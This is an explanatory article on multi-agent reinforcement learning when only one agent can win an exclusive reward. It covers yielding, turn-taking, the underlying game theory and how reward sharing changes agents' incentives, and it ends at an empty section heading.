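# Yielding and reward sharing among learning agents when only one can reach the goal

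## What exclusive rewards and yielding are

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. Some of its tasks offer an *exclusive reward*, which goes in full only to an agent that reaches the goal first and alone. For example, suppose two agents each stand two steps from a goal worth 100. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to step forward or stand still. The first to arrive alone gets the 100 and the other gets nothing. If both arrive in the same round, neither gets anything. Either way, both return to their starting places and a new contest begins.

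An agent that steps forward whatever the other does is *rushing*. An agent that holds back from a goal it could compete for, so that the other can reach it, is *yielding*. A simultaneous arrival is a *collision*. The letter r stands for the full reward, here 100, and c for the *collision payoff*, the amount each agent receives in a collision, here 0. Two agents that always rush always collide and earn nothing. If one agent yielded in each contest, the pair would earn 100 per contest, but the agent that yielded would get nothing in that contest. *Turn-taking* would spread the reward by rotating which agent yields over repeated contests, so that each wins regularly. The question is whether agents that each learn only from their own reward start taking turns when nobody imposes it.

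The same structure appears in engineering. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of autonomous vehicles sharing a single-lane bridge. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) adds wireless devices competing for one channel and computing jobs waiting for one execution slot.

### How one agent learns

In the standard picture, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent repeatedly observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. In the running example, the state is where the two agents stand. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on the state, such as "always step forward". An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a final one, so each contest for the goal is an episode.

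The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ to the power k, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues use γ = 0.999 in their simulations, which makes an agent very patient, at least within an episode. If it walks straight to the goal and wins on its second step, it values the prize at 99.9 when it sets out. Three rounds of waiting on the way would lower that to 99.6.

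*Q-learning* is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy. In its tabular form the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the return from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. After each step, which leads to a new state s′, the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

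The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent experienced and what its table predicted, and the *learning rate* α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

If α is 0.3 and the table starts at zero, an agent that steps forward from one step away and wins alone raises its entry for that last step from 0 to 30. A second such win raises it to 51, and a third to about 66. Value also spreads backwards through the episode, one step at a time. The first step never brings a reward directly, but its entry rises to about 9 in the second contest because that step leads to a state whose best entry is now 30.

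The effect of a reward does not carry back into the previous episode. Murphy explains that a final state has a value of zero because nothing more can happen in that episode, so the last correction uses only the reward.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry in its table might never learn what the other actions are worth, so it needs *exploration*. In the usual method, ε-greedy, the agent chooses at random with probability ε and follows its table otherwise. In the simulations of Papadopoulos and colleagues, ε starts at 0.9 and falls steadily to 0.004.

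### Several learners at once

A problem with more than one agent is formally a *Markov game*. It has states, like the single-agent problem, but the next state and each agent's own reward depend on what all the agents do. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes games in which all agents share one reward, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and mixed-motive games, in which agents have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. The contest for the goal is mixed-motive because both agents lose if they collide, but each does better if the other yields.

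*Independent learners* are agents that each learn from their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. They need no communication or central trainer, so they are the natural way to test whether yielding can emerge from learning alone. However, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an independent Q-learner's table still reflects what the other agents did during training.

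That is a problem when the other agents are learning too. Suppose two agents each stand one step from the goal. Stepping forward earns 100 if the other stands still and nothing if the other steps too, so the right entry for "step forward" depends on the other agent's policy, which keeps changing. An entry of 51 drops to about 36 after one collision. Researchers call this the moving target problem, and according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), it gets worse the less the agents know about one another's policies.

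Game theory offers two ideas for judging where such learning might settle. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives each driver 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. One equilibrium is for the first driver to swerve and the second to drive on, because the first would drop from 1 to 0 by driving on and the second from 4 to 3 by swerving. The reverse is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which driver should give way.

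A *social dilemma* is a situation in which individual and collective rationality pull apart. Leibo and colleagues make this exact for two players who can each cooperate or defect:

- Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (in Chicken, where swerving is cooperation, 3 against 0).
- Mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector (3 against 1).
- Mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited (3 against 2.5).
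- There is a reason to defect all the same. It may be greed, when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating (4 against 3), or fear, when mutual defection pays more than being exploited. Chicken has only the greed.

They then apply the same inequalities to Markov games, comparing whole policies rather than single moves. This suits yielding, because an agent that stands still for one round has not necessarily yielded. Whether an exclusive reward meets all these conditions depends on c and on which policies count as cooperation.

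### Three kinds of yielding

Researchers describe as yielding, or as giving way, acts that cost the agent very different things.

An agent can give way within an episode. A vehicle that lets another onto the single-lane bridge crosses a little later, and with a discount factor near 1 the delay barely reduces its return. *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) describes pedestrians in a busy marketplace who keep out of one another's way like this. The pedestrians work out what to do at each encounter and need no convention about who goes first.

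An agent can also give up a whole contest for a chance to win a later one. In the running example, the episode ends when the first agent arrives, so the agent that yielded never reaches the goal and gets 0. It can make up for this only in another contest, and only if the other agent then holds back.

An agent can also hand over a tool that only one agent can hold at a time, such as a key that two robots need. The robot that gives up the key can't use it while the other has it. But the handover is visible, and before the episode ends, the first robot may get the key back or the other robot's work may benefit both.

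When the reward is strictly exclusive, an agent that yields gives up a whole contest, and there is good reason to expect this to be the hardest of the three cases to learn. At the bridge, the reward for waiting arrives in the same episode as the waiting, so Q-learning can pass its value back step by step. The same is true of the key if it returns in time. An agent that gives up the goal ends its episode with a reward of 0, and if it wins the next contest, the credit goes to the moves it made in that contest. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the learner cannot recognise that "losing now" leads to "winning later", because with n agents the benefit arrives n episodes later, which is out of reach even at γ = 0.999. In the standard form of the update, no discount factor would help, however close to 1, because the update does not count rewards from after the episode ends. Treating the whole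 series of contests as one long episode would remove that barrier, though the benefit would still be several contests away.

Yielding also benefits an agent only if another agent yields in return. An agent that holds back while the other keeps rushing for the goal gives up the reward. Early in training, the other agent's moves are mostly random, so there is no reliable reciprocity for the yielding agent to discover.

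To take turns, agents need some way to tell whose turn it is. Every contest starts from the same positions, so if the state contains only positions, two agents with fixed policies and no randomness do exactly the same thing each time and cannot alternate. If the state also records who won last, two agents can alternate by holding back after a win and heading for the goal after a loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues test learners with and without this record. They claim that both versions can represent a strict rotation, but with positions alone that seems possible only if the agents' tables keep changing from one contest to the next.

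### Collisions, yielding and rotation

Three questions about the behaviour that learning produces are easily confused: whether the agents stop colliding, whether one of them yields, and whether they take turns yielding. Ten contests between agents A and B show how the answers can differ.

| What happens in ten contests | Collisions | Does someone yield? | Does yielding rotate? | Reward to A and B |
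|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rush every time | 10 | No | No | 0 and 0 |
| B holds back every time | 0 | Yes, always B | No | 1,000 and 0 |
| B holds back five times, then A does | 0 | Yes | Only once | 500 and 500 |
| They hold back alternately | 0 | Yes | Every contest | 500 and 500 |

The second row is a *monopoly*, a settled pattern in which the same agent always wins. It wastes no reward, so a researcher who looked only at the total reward would score it the same as turn-taking. The researcher could detect the monopoly by checking how evenly the agents split the reward, but would need the order of the wins to distinguish the third row from the fourth. The fourth row is *perfect alternation*, in which each of n agents wins alone exactly once in every n consecutive contests, and so waits through exactly n − 1 contests between wins.

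A fall in collisions is also weak evidence of yielding because agents that explore at random often reach the goal in different rounds. The agent that arrives second loses without having held back for the other.

### Where the setting came from

Papadopoulos and colleagues trace this kind of game back to congestion games, which R. W. Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, what a player gets from a resource depends on how many others use it. In 1982, Reinhard Selten and Werner Güth introduced a market-entry game, in which players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market of limited capacity, and everyone's payoff collapses if too many enter. When the market has room for only one entrant and those who stay out get nothing, this is the one-shot game most similar to the contest for the goal. In the El Farol bar problem of 1994, players repeatedly choose whether to go to a bar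 that may be crowded. Work in this tradition mostly studies how many players enter, rather than which player gets in or whether it is the same one every time.

This issue is central to the Battle of the Exes, a two-person game that Hawkins and Goldstone devised. Two former partners take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. The better shop is worth a and the worse one b, with a > b > 0. If they choose the same shop, both get nothing. In the experimental version, each player steers a figure on a screen towards one of two targets, worth 1 and 2 cents or 1 and 4 cents. Under the "ballistic" rules, players commit to a target before anything moves. Under the "dynamic" rules, they can change course at any time and see where the other is heading. Over repeated rounds, they can be both efficient and fair by alternating, or by each keeping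 to one location while chance decides which location pays more that round.

The version for n agents was first called Multi-agent Battle of the Exes and is now called the *Honey-Jar Game*. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a group of bear cubs around one jar of honey. The cubs can't communicate, but each starts a few steps from the jar, so the others can see whether it approaches or hangs back. A cub that reaches the jar alone gets 100. If several cubs but not all of them arrive together, each gets a small fixed amount, either 100/n or 100/n², which is 10 or 1 for ten cubs. If all arrive together, the opening jams and nobody gets anything. With two cubs, every collision involves everyone, so c is 0 and the game is the same as the running example.

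The change of name reflects a difference in rewards. In the Battle of the Exes, the player who yields still gets the worse coffee, whereas a cub that yields gets nothing. Experiments on the older game therefore study a setting closely related to exclusive rewards, but in which yielding earns an immediate reward.

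## Theory: when exclusive rewards create a social dilemma

If two agents, A and B, each choose one policy, rushing or yielding, for a whole contest, their payoffs fit in a two-by-two table. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B rushes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes | c, c | r, 0 |
| A yields | 0, r | 0, 0 |

The table leaves out the race, so neither agent can see the other approaching the goal and change its own choice in response. If both yield, neither wins. In the Honey-Jar simulations of Papadopoulos and colleagues, an episode ends without a winner if no agent reaches the goal within 100 rounds.

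An agent that rushes receives r if the other yields and c if the other also rushes, while an agent that yields receives 0 in either case. The best reply to an agent that rushes therefore depends only on whether c is above or below zero, whereas a collision reduces the pair's total reward by r − 2c compared with one agent rushing and the other yielding.

If c is negative, as when a wireless device spends energy on a transmission that fails, an agent should yield to one that rushes. There are then two equilibria in which one agent rushes and the other yields, as in Chicken (also called hawk-dove). But Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, reserve that name for games in which a player who yields does better if the other yields too. Here an agent that yields gets 0 either way, so the game is what they call a best-shot public good game.

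When c is negative, there is also an equilibrium in which each agent rushes at random with probability r/(r − c). If r = 100 and c = −100, each rushes half the time. Each agent's expected reward is then 0, because an agent will randomise only if rushing and yielding have the same expected reward, and yielding always gives 0. The expected losses from collisions cancel the expected gains from reaching the goal. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) observes that the equilibria of this game are either efficient or fair but never both.

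When c is zero, as in the running example and the two-agent Honey-Jar Game, rushing is *weakly dominant*, meaning that it never gives a lower reward than yielding and sometimes gives a higher one. An agent gets 0 whatever it does if the other agent is certain to rush, so every outcome in which at least one agent rushes is an equilibrium, including the one in which both rush. Papadopoulos and colleagues correctly note that perfect alternation is a Nash equilibrium when two agents each make a single simultaneous choice per episode. Permanent monopoly and permanent collision are also equilibria, so knowing that alternation is one does little to predict what learners will do.

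When c is between 0 and r/2, rushing is *strictly dominant*, meaning that it earns an agent a higher reward whatever the other agent does. In a single contest, two self-interested agents therefore both rush and get c each. With r = 100 and c = 20, they collect 40 in total, which is 60 less than the full reward.

When c = r/2, two agents that both rush collide and split the prize equally, with none of it wasted. Yielding can't raise their total reward and only changes how they divide it. If c is greater than r/2, the pair earns more by colliding than by letting one agent win.

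### Why this is not the standard prisoner's dilemma

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players do best as a pair when both cooperate, though each gains by defecting. The contest with c = 20 is similar in that rushing, like defecting, is dominant. It differs in that both agents get 0 if both yield, which is worse than the 20 they get if both rush. Yielding helps only when the other agent doesn't yield, so cooperation in any one contest has to be asymmetric, and the agents can even out their rewards only over a series of contests.

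This matters for the definition of a social dilemma by Leibo and colleagues, which requires mutual cooperation to pay more than mutual defection. If cooperation means always yielding, the contest fails that test for any positive c. If it means alternating, the test gives a different answer. Suppose an alternating agent keeps to its schedule whatever the other does. With r = 100, the average payoffs per contest are:

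| c | Each agent when both alternate | Each agent when both rush | A rusher facing an alternator | An alternator facing a rusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 50 | −20 | 40 | −10 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 10 |

At c = 20, every condition holds. Greed is present because an agent facing an alternator gets 60 by rushing and 50 by alternating. Fear is present because an agent facing a rusher gets 10 by alternating and 20 by rushing. These are the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent chooses a policy for a series of contests. The same holds for any c between 0 and r/2.

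At c = 0 both the greed and the fear disappear, since rushing gains nothing against an agent that alternates regardless. At c = −20 rushing lowers the rusher's reward by 10 per contest. The danger in these cases is that the other agent gives up, because an agent that keeps rushing until its rival stops trying then gets 100 per contest, twice what it would get by alternating. Cigler and Faltings call this the "bully" strategy, a name from earlier work by Littman and Stone.

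### How much patience alternation needs

Repeating the contest can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose two agents alternate, and both rush in every later contest if either cheats. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to a reward in the next contest relative to the same reward now. An agent has a reason to cheat only when its turn is to yield. If it yields, it gets nothing now, r in the next contest, nothing in the one after, and so on:

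0 + δr + 0 + δ³r + … = δr/(1 − δ²)

If it rushes instead, it gets c now and c in every later contest, which is worth c/(1 − δ). Yielding is at least as good when

δr/(1 − δ²) ≥ c/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ c/(r − c).

The threat is credible because rushing is a best reply to rushing whenever c is at least 0. For r = 100 and c = 20, the threshold is 20/80, or 0.25. It rises with the collision payoff, to 0.43 at c = 30 and 0.67 at c = 40, and approaches 1 as c approaches 50. If c is zero or negative, agents need no patience to sustain alternation, because an agent gains nothing in the current contest by colliding.

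Lau and Mui derive the same threshold as a special case of a formula for all symmetric two-player games in which the pair earns most when the players act differently. The threshold stays the same if cheating sends the players back to settling who goes first, a milder punishment than permanent rushing. It falls when part of the winner's payoff goes to the agent that yields, which is one reason to expect reward sharing to help.

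The weight δ is different from the discount factor γ, which applies to steps within a contest. δ can also stand for the probability that another contest will follow. With c = 20, alternation is then stable even if that probability is only one in four.

In theory, then, modest patience is enough for agents to alternate. If patient agents still fail to do so, they may be unable to settle who goes first or to tell whose turn it is. Their learning rule may also ignore later contests. A Q-learner whose update stops at the end of each episode effectively has δ = 0, so it fails the condition for every positive c and is indifferent at c = 0.

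### The Honey-Jar Game with more than two agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues give no reward when all n agents reach the goal together. When at least two but not all arrive together, each gets a fixed share of the reward r, either r/n or r/n². Oddly, this means that larger partial ties waste less of the reward. With ten agents, r = 100 and a share of r/n, two agents that arrive together get 10 each and waste 80, while nine get 10 each and waste only 10. If the tenth joins them, they all get nothing. With the smaller share, r/n², nine arrivals get only 9 in total. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose a fixed share so that the penalty for a tie would not vary with the number of agents that tied, and zero reward for a full tie so that a total failure to coordinate would not count as partial success.

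Rushing is weakly dominant for every n, but perfect alternation is harder to sustain with three or more agents than with two. With two agents, a yielding agent would gain nothing by joining the winner, but with three or more it would collect the fixed share. A lone winner is therefore not an equilibrium of a single contest with three or more agents, and only the prospect of later contests can sustain alternation.

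The same reasoning as before gives the patience this requires. The agent that has just won is the most tempted to cheat, because in the next contest its turn is n − 1 contests away. If it waits, its future wins are worth δⁿ⁻¹r/(1 − δⁿ). If it joins in and everybody rushes from then on, it gets r/n once and nothing afterwards. Waiting is at least as good when nδⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ ≥ 1, which requires a δ of about 0.53 for three agents and 0.77 for ten. With the smaller share, the figures are about 0.33 and 0.60. Ten agents therefore need more patience than two, but not a great deal of it.

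### Congestion, market entry and the El Farol bar

When all n agents choose simultaneously between rushing and yielding, the Honey-Jar Game is a congestion game in Rosenthal's sense, because each arrival's payoff depends only on how many others arrive. Rosenthal proved that such games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. His proof uses a *potential function*, a single number that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any agent that switches its choice. For the honey jar, the potential is r for the first arrival, plus the fixed share for each further arrival up to n − 1, plus nothing for the last. Each agent that joins raises the potential by what it gains, until n − 1 agents have arrived. The last agent gains nothing by joining, so the stable outcomes are the crowded ones, in which n − 1 or n agents arrive.

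Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a version in which k agents that arrive simultaneously each get r/k, the standard payoff in a congestion game with one resource. Ties then waste none of the reward, and with two agents this is the case c = r/2. In another version, each agent gets r/k², so the total reward falls as more agents arrive together. With two agents, c is then r/4 and the patience threshold is one third.

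Unlike the honey jar, market-entry games and the El Farol problem penalize crowding. A firm that enters an overfull market usually does worse than if it had stayed out, and a visitor to a packed bar would have been happier at home. In the two-agent matrix, this means c is negative, so crowding drives some players away. Experiments by Rapoport and colleagues in 1998, which Papadopoulos and colleagues cite, found that the number of entrants settles near the market's capacity even though it is hard to predict who will enter. In the honey jar, an agent in the worst collision gets 0, the same as if it had stayed away, so collisions don't drive agents away. Evidence that people or programs learn to avoid a crowded market is therefore weak evidence that they would learn to yield an exclusive reward.

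### How identical agents settle whose turn it is

Even if alternation would be stable once it started, the players must first settle who goes first. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, point out that identical players cannot follow advice such as "one of you rush and the other yield". They have no names or visible differences, so neither knows which part of the advice is meant for it. If both reason the same way, only chance can make them act differently. Once one has won and the other has yielded, they can base their later behaviour on that difference.

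Lau and Mui analyse a simple strategy of this kind. Both players rush with the same probability p in each contest until one of them rushes alone. From then on, each does what the other did in the previous contest, so they strictly alternate. If either player departs from this pattern, both go back to randomising. The chance that exactly one player rushes is 2p(1 − p), so it takes 1/(2p(1 − p)) contests on average to get a lone winner. This average is lowest when p is one half, at two contests.

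The players don't choose one half, because each would rather have the first win. Lau and Mui prove that if any pair of strategies of this type is an equilibrium, there is only one such pair and both players use the same p. When c is positive, that p is above one half. For r = 100 and c = 20, their formula gives:

| Weight on the next contest, δ | Probability of rushing, p | Average number of contests to get a lone winner |
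|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 2.4 |

Players with δ = 0.3 are patient enough to keep taking turns, but they can expect about 15 wasted contests before they start alternating. At δ = 0.9 the wait is short, and each player earns about 9% less than it would if the pair split the prizes equally from the start. These results assume that the players know the payoffs, see each other's past actions and expect each other to follow the strategy. An independent learner starts without knowing the payoffs or having any expectations about the other agent.

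Using the matrix with c = 0, Kuzmics and colleagues show that identical, far-sighted players would do badly under a convention in which the first lone winner keeps winning. If the first player to yield gets nothing ever after, neither will yield, and they collide forever. A milder inequality also wastes much of the reward. Suppose the first lone winner will get 80% of later prizes and the other player 20%, and both are very patient. Each then rushes almost every time in the hope of getting the larger share. A player that yielded would get the 20% almost at once. Since the players must be indifferent between rushing and yielding, each expects only about 20 per contest. Together they collect about 40 out of 100 and lose the rest while competing for the larger share.

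If the later shares are equal, winning first brings no lasting advantage. Each player rushes half the time, one soon wins alone, and each expects close to 50. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that equal sharing is the only fully efficient division that very patient identical players can sustain, at least among strategies that don't change until the first lone win. They also prove a limit on inequality that doesn't require this restriction or assume that players care about fairness. As δ approaches 1, a player cannot expect more than three quarters of the available reward, even if it is the first to win alone.

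The loss comes from the contest to become the monopolist, not from a monopoly that already exists. Agents enter that contest only if they foresee what winning is worth. Learners that fall into fixed roles by accident may therefore avoid most of the loss, so the argument doesn't rule out monopoly among them.

Equal shares don't require strict alternation. Under alternation, the first winner always gets its reward one contest earlier than the other player, which gives it a slight advantage. For very patient players, the fairest order gives each prize to the player whose discounted total is lower. This produces the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. But no strategy with finite memory can produce this order indefinitely, whereas alternation requires a player to remember only who won last. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore expect taking turns to be the pattern people find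 natural.

### Learning turns from a common signal

Cigler and Faltings study agents that know much less. Each of N wireless devices always has data to send over a limited number of channels. A transmission succeeds only if no other device uses the channel at the same time, and a failed one carries a penalty, so c is negative. The devices can't see who else is transmitting, but they all observe the same signal, which can take K values and need not be related to the problem. It could be a clock or the decimal part of a share price.

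Each device keeps a table that tells it what to do for each value of the signal. With one channel, the learning rule works as follows:

1. At first, the device transmits whatever the signal is.
2. If it transmits and succeeds, it keeps that entry in its table.
3. If it transmits and collides, it changes the entry to "stay quiet" with probability p.
4. If it stays quiet and finds the channel free, it changes the entry back to "transmit".

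For each signal value, collisions reduce the number of devices still trying. If exactly one remains, it succeeds and keeps the slot permanently. If all of them drop out at once, they all find the channel free and start again. With two devices and p = 1/2, this process settles after an average of 2.5 contests at that value. Cigler and Faltings prove that it settles with probability 1. For one signal value, the expected time grows no faster than log N divided by p(1 − p). For K values, this bound is multiplied by roughly K log K.

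The result is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a common signal determines each agent's action and no agent gains by deviating while the others comply. Every slot has exactly one user, but the slots may be unevenly distributed because the user for each signal value is decided separately and at random. Cigler and Faltings measure this with the Jain index, which is 1 when all agents have equal shares and 1/N when one agent has everything. For one channel, N devices and K signal values, their formula gives an index of K/(K + N − 1). Ten devices with ten signal values have an index of 0.53, and they need 81 values to reach 0.9. In their simulations, the shares became more even when devices that already held many slots backed off more readily.

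According to Cigler and Faltings, Wang and colleagues implemented the method on real wireless hardware in 2011, using the transmitted data as the signal, and achieved two to three times the throughput of random-access protocols such as ALOHA. Under ALOHA, at most about 37% of transmissions succeed.

Two assumptions limit how far this applies to exclusive rewards in general. The first is that c, the reward for a collision, is negative. If it were 20, an agent signaled to yield would gain 20 by rushing anyway, so no signal could make yielding worthwhile in a single contest. The second is that the devices cooperate. They yield in step 3 because the designer programmed them to, not because they learned from their rewards that yielding is beneficial. A device that kept transmitting instead would eventually have the channel to itself at every value of the signal.

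Cigler and Faltings leave such bullies to a companion paper, *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*. There they consider rational agents that randomise in the same way until their actions differ and then follow a convention. They extend V. Bhaskar's earlier two-agent solution to any number of agents and resources.

### Courtesy backed by a quota

Danassis and Faltings (2018), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, use an outside authority to restrain the bully. They define courtesy as backing off with a fixed probability after every collision. They accept that courtesy alone is not rational for a self-interested agent, so they add a monitor that records successful uses of each resource and limits each agent to one signal value per cycle. The number of signal values is the number of agents divided by the number of resources, rounded up, which provides enough slots for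 every agent. An agent that exceeds its quota is punished. For instance, a wireless access point could stop relaying its data.

Under the quota, a bully can at best get one success per cycle from the beginning. A courteous agent gets the same once the group has settled, and loses only through collisions and missed turns before then. The expected length of that period doesn't depend on δ, so as δ approaches 1 the loss becomes negligible compared with the rewards that follow. Danassis and Faltings prove that for any small fraction ε there is a δ high enough that a courteous agent gets more than 1 − ε of the best payoff it could get by any other strategy. This is an approximate equilibrium, and it may require a δ far above the two-agent threshold of 0.25.

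They also compared courteous agents with bandit algorithms, which learn from their own rewards which of several options pays best. A success was worth 1, a collision −1 and yielding 0. With four agents and two resources, courteous agents earned an average discounted total of 45, while the bandit algorithms lost between 59 and 72. EXP3, the simplest of these algorithms, had a Jain index of 0.5, the same as if two of the four agents always won and the other two never did. The courteous agents scored a perfect 1 because their quota guaranteed it. A built-in rule for yielding can therefore prevent large losses, but nothing in the comparison suggests that these learners would find such a rule themselves.

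Agents in larger groups benefited from being more courteous. With 256 agents and 16 resources, even courteous agents lost on average, because collisions while they were settling outweighed later successes. Agents that backed off after one collision in ten lost 63, compared with 19 for those that backed off after nine in ten.

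## Theory: what reward sharing changes

A quota makes yielding safe by punishing agents that win too often. *Reward sharing* instead gives part of the winner's reward to the agents that yield.

A table of weights can describe any sharing rule. The weight w_ij is the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, and w_ii is the fraction agent i keeps, so each agent's weights add up to 1. Under pure self-interest, each agent keeps all of its own reward. Under a *team reward*, every weight is 1/n, so every agent gets the group's average reward. The simplest rules in between are symmetric, with each agent keeping a fraction 1 − s of its reward and dividing the rest equally among the others. With two agents, s = 1/2 is a team reward, and a higher s gives each agent a larger stake in the other's reward than in its own.

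### Rules, preferences and chosen transfers

Under a fixed sharing rule, the winner gives a fraction s of its reward to the agent that yielded. If s = 0.2 and the winner earns 100, it keeps 80 and the other agent gets 20.

An altruistic preference changes only what an agent tries to maximise, so an altruistic agent that yields still receives no reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that adds λ times the average reward of the others to its own, where λ is zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) weights an agent's own reward and the rewards of others separately. With two agents, λ = s/(1 − s) creates the same incentives as a share of s, so a share of 0.2 corresponds to λ = 0.25.

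Agents can also choose the transfers themselves. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021), each agent learns one policy for acting and another for setting its own weights, which it can change at every step. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler rule, in which an agent keeps its weights while its losses are falling and changes them otherwise.

### A contest between two agents

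With a fixed symmetric share s, the payoffs for rushing and yielding become:

| | B rushes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes | c, c | (1 − s)r, sr |
| A yields | sr, (1 − s)r | 0, 0 |

A collision still gives each agent c because the amounts they exchange cancel out. If the other agent rushes, an agent now gets sr by yielding and c by rushing, so yielding is at least as good as rushing when s ≥ c/r. For r = 100 and c = 20, the threshold is 0.2.

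Smaller shares also help, by reducing the patience that alternation needs. When the threat is permanent rushing, the condition on δ, the weight on the next contest, becomes

δ ≥ (c − sr)/((1 − s)r − c).

With c = 20, this is 0.25 without sharing, 0.14 at s = 0.1 and zero at s = 0.2. The zero value matters most for independent learners that ignore later contests, because sharing rewards them for yielding within the same episode. With a learning rate of 0.3 and s = 0.2, an agent that stands still while the other wins raises its table entry for standing still from 0 to 6, whereas the entry would stay at 0 without sharing.

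The share also determines which role an agent prefers. Each agent would rather win when s is below 1/2, would rather the other won when s is above 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2. But if the other agent is certain to yield, rushing still earns the agent (1 − s)r, while yielding earns it nothing. So for any s between c/r and 1, an agent's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

When c = 0, the result is exactly the Battle of the Exes, with the better coffee worth (1 − s)r and the worse one sr. The version with prizes of 1 and 2 cents corresponds to s = 1/3, and the version with 1 and 4 cents to s = 1/5. Experiments on that game therefore test an exclusive reward with sharing already included.

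### Sharing doesn't decide who goes

Suppose c = 0 and the agents cannot tell themselves apart, so each rushes with the same probability p. Rushing earns (1 − p)(1 − s)r on average and yielding earns psr. These are equal when p = 1 − s, so exactly one agent arrives with probability 2s(1 − s).

| Share s | Probability that each rushes | Exactly one arrives | Both collide | Neither goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
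| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% | 4% | 64% |

Even at s = 1/2, where the agents receive identical rewards, they waste half the contests. As s increases, the agents collide less often but more often both wait. With a positive c, the probability of rushing is (1 − s)r/(r − c). At c = 20 and s = 1/2, this is 0.625, and the pair collects an average of 62.5 per contest, which is more than the 40 they get by always colliding but well short of 100.

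Agents that remember the last contest can do much better. If they follow Lau and Mui's strategy with s = 1/2 and c = 0, neither has a reason to fight for the first win, so they start alternating after two contests on average, which is the minimum. A common signal would be even faster. Sharing also lets a signal work when c is positive, because an agent told to yield gains nothing by disobeying if s is at least c/r.

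### Equal incomes without turns

Alternation over ten contests gives each agent 500 at any symmetric share. A monopoly, in which the same agent wins every time, gives the agents 1,000 and 0 without sharing, 800 and 200 at s = 0.2, and 500 each at s = 1/2. Under a team reward (s = 1/2), agents therefore have no reason to prefer alternation to monopoly, so sharing can equalize their rewards without leading them to take turns.

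If only income matters, a monopoly with s = 1/2 is as good as alternation. But if each agent needs to cross the bridge or use the channel itself, the monopoly is a failure, and a researcher who looked only at incomes after sharing would miss it.

Under partial sharing, players still have a larger share to compete for. At s = 0.2, if the convention is that the first player to win alone keeps winning, that player gets 80% of each later prize and the other gets 20%. In Kuzmics and colleagues' model, this split leads identical players to waste much of the reward. At s = 1/2, the shares are equal, so neither player has a larger one to compete for.

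Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that maximising a group's total reward can produce very unequal outcomes. They instead have agents maximise a weighted sum of the logarithms of everyone's long-run rewards. As one agent's total approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so an outcome where one agent keeps all the reward scores as badly as possible. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so this objective can't score a single contest with only one winner and only makes sense over a series in which every agent wins something.

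### More than two agents

In the Honey-Jar Game with three or more agents, an agent is tempted to join a lone winner and collect the fixed share. If a partial tie gives each arrival r/n, yielding is at least as good as joining once s ≥ 1/2, however many agents there are. With ten agents and s = 1/2, both choices give about 5.6. If a tie gives each arrival r/n², the threshold is only 1/(n + 2), which is a fifth for three agents and a twelfth for ten.

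Identical agents still have to settle who goes. If each of n agents rushes with the same probability, the chance that exactly one does is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. This maximum is 50% for two agents and 39% for ten, and it approaches 37% in large groups, the same ceiling as in ALOHA. A team reward may also give learners only a weak incentive to let one agent win alone. If r = 10 and each tied agent gets r/n, then when nine out of ten arrive together, every agent receives the team total of 9, compared with 10 when one wins alone.

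### The self-interest level

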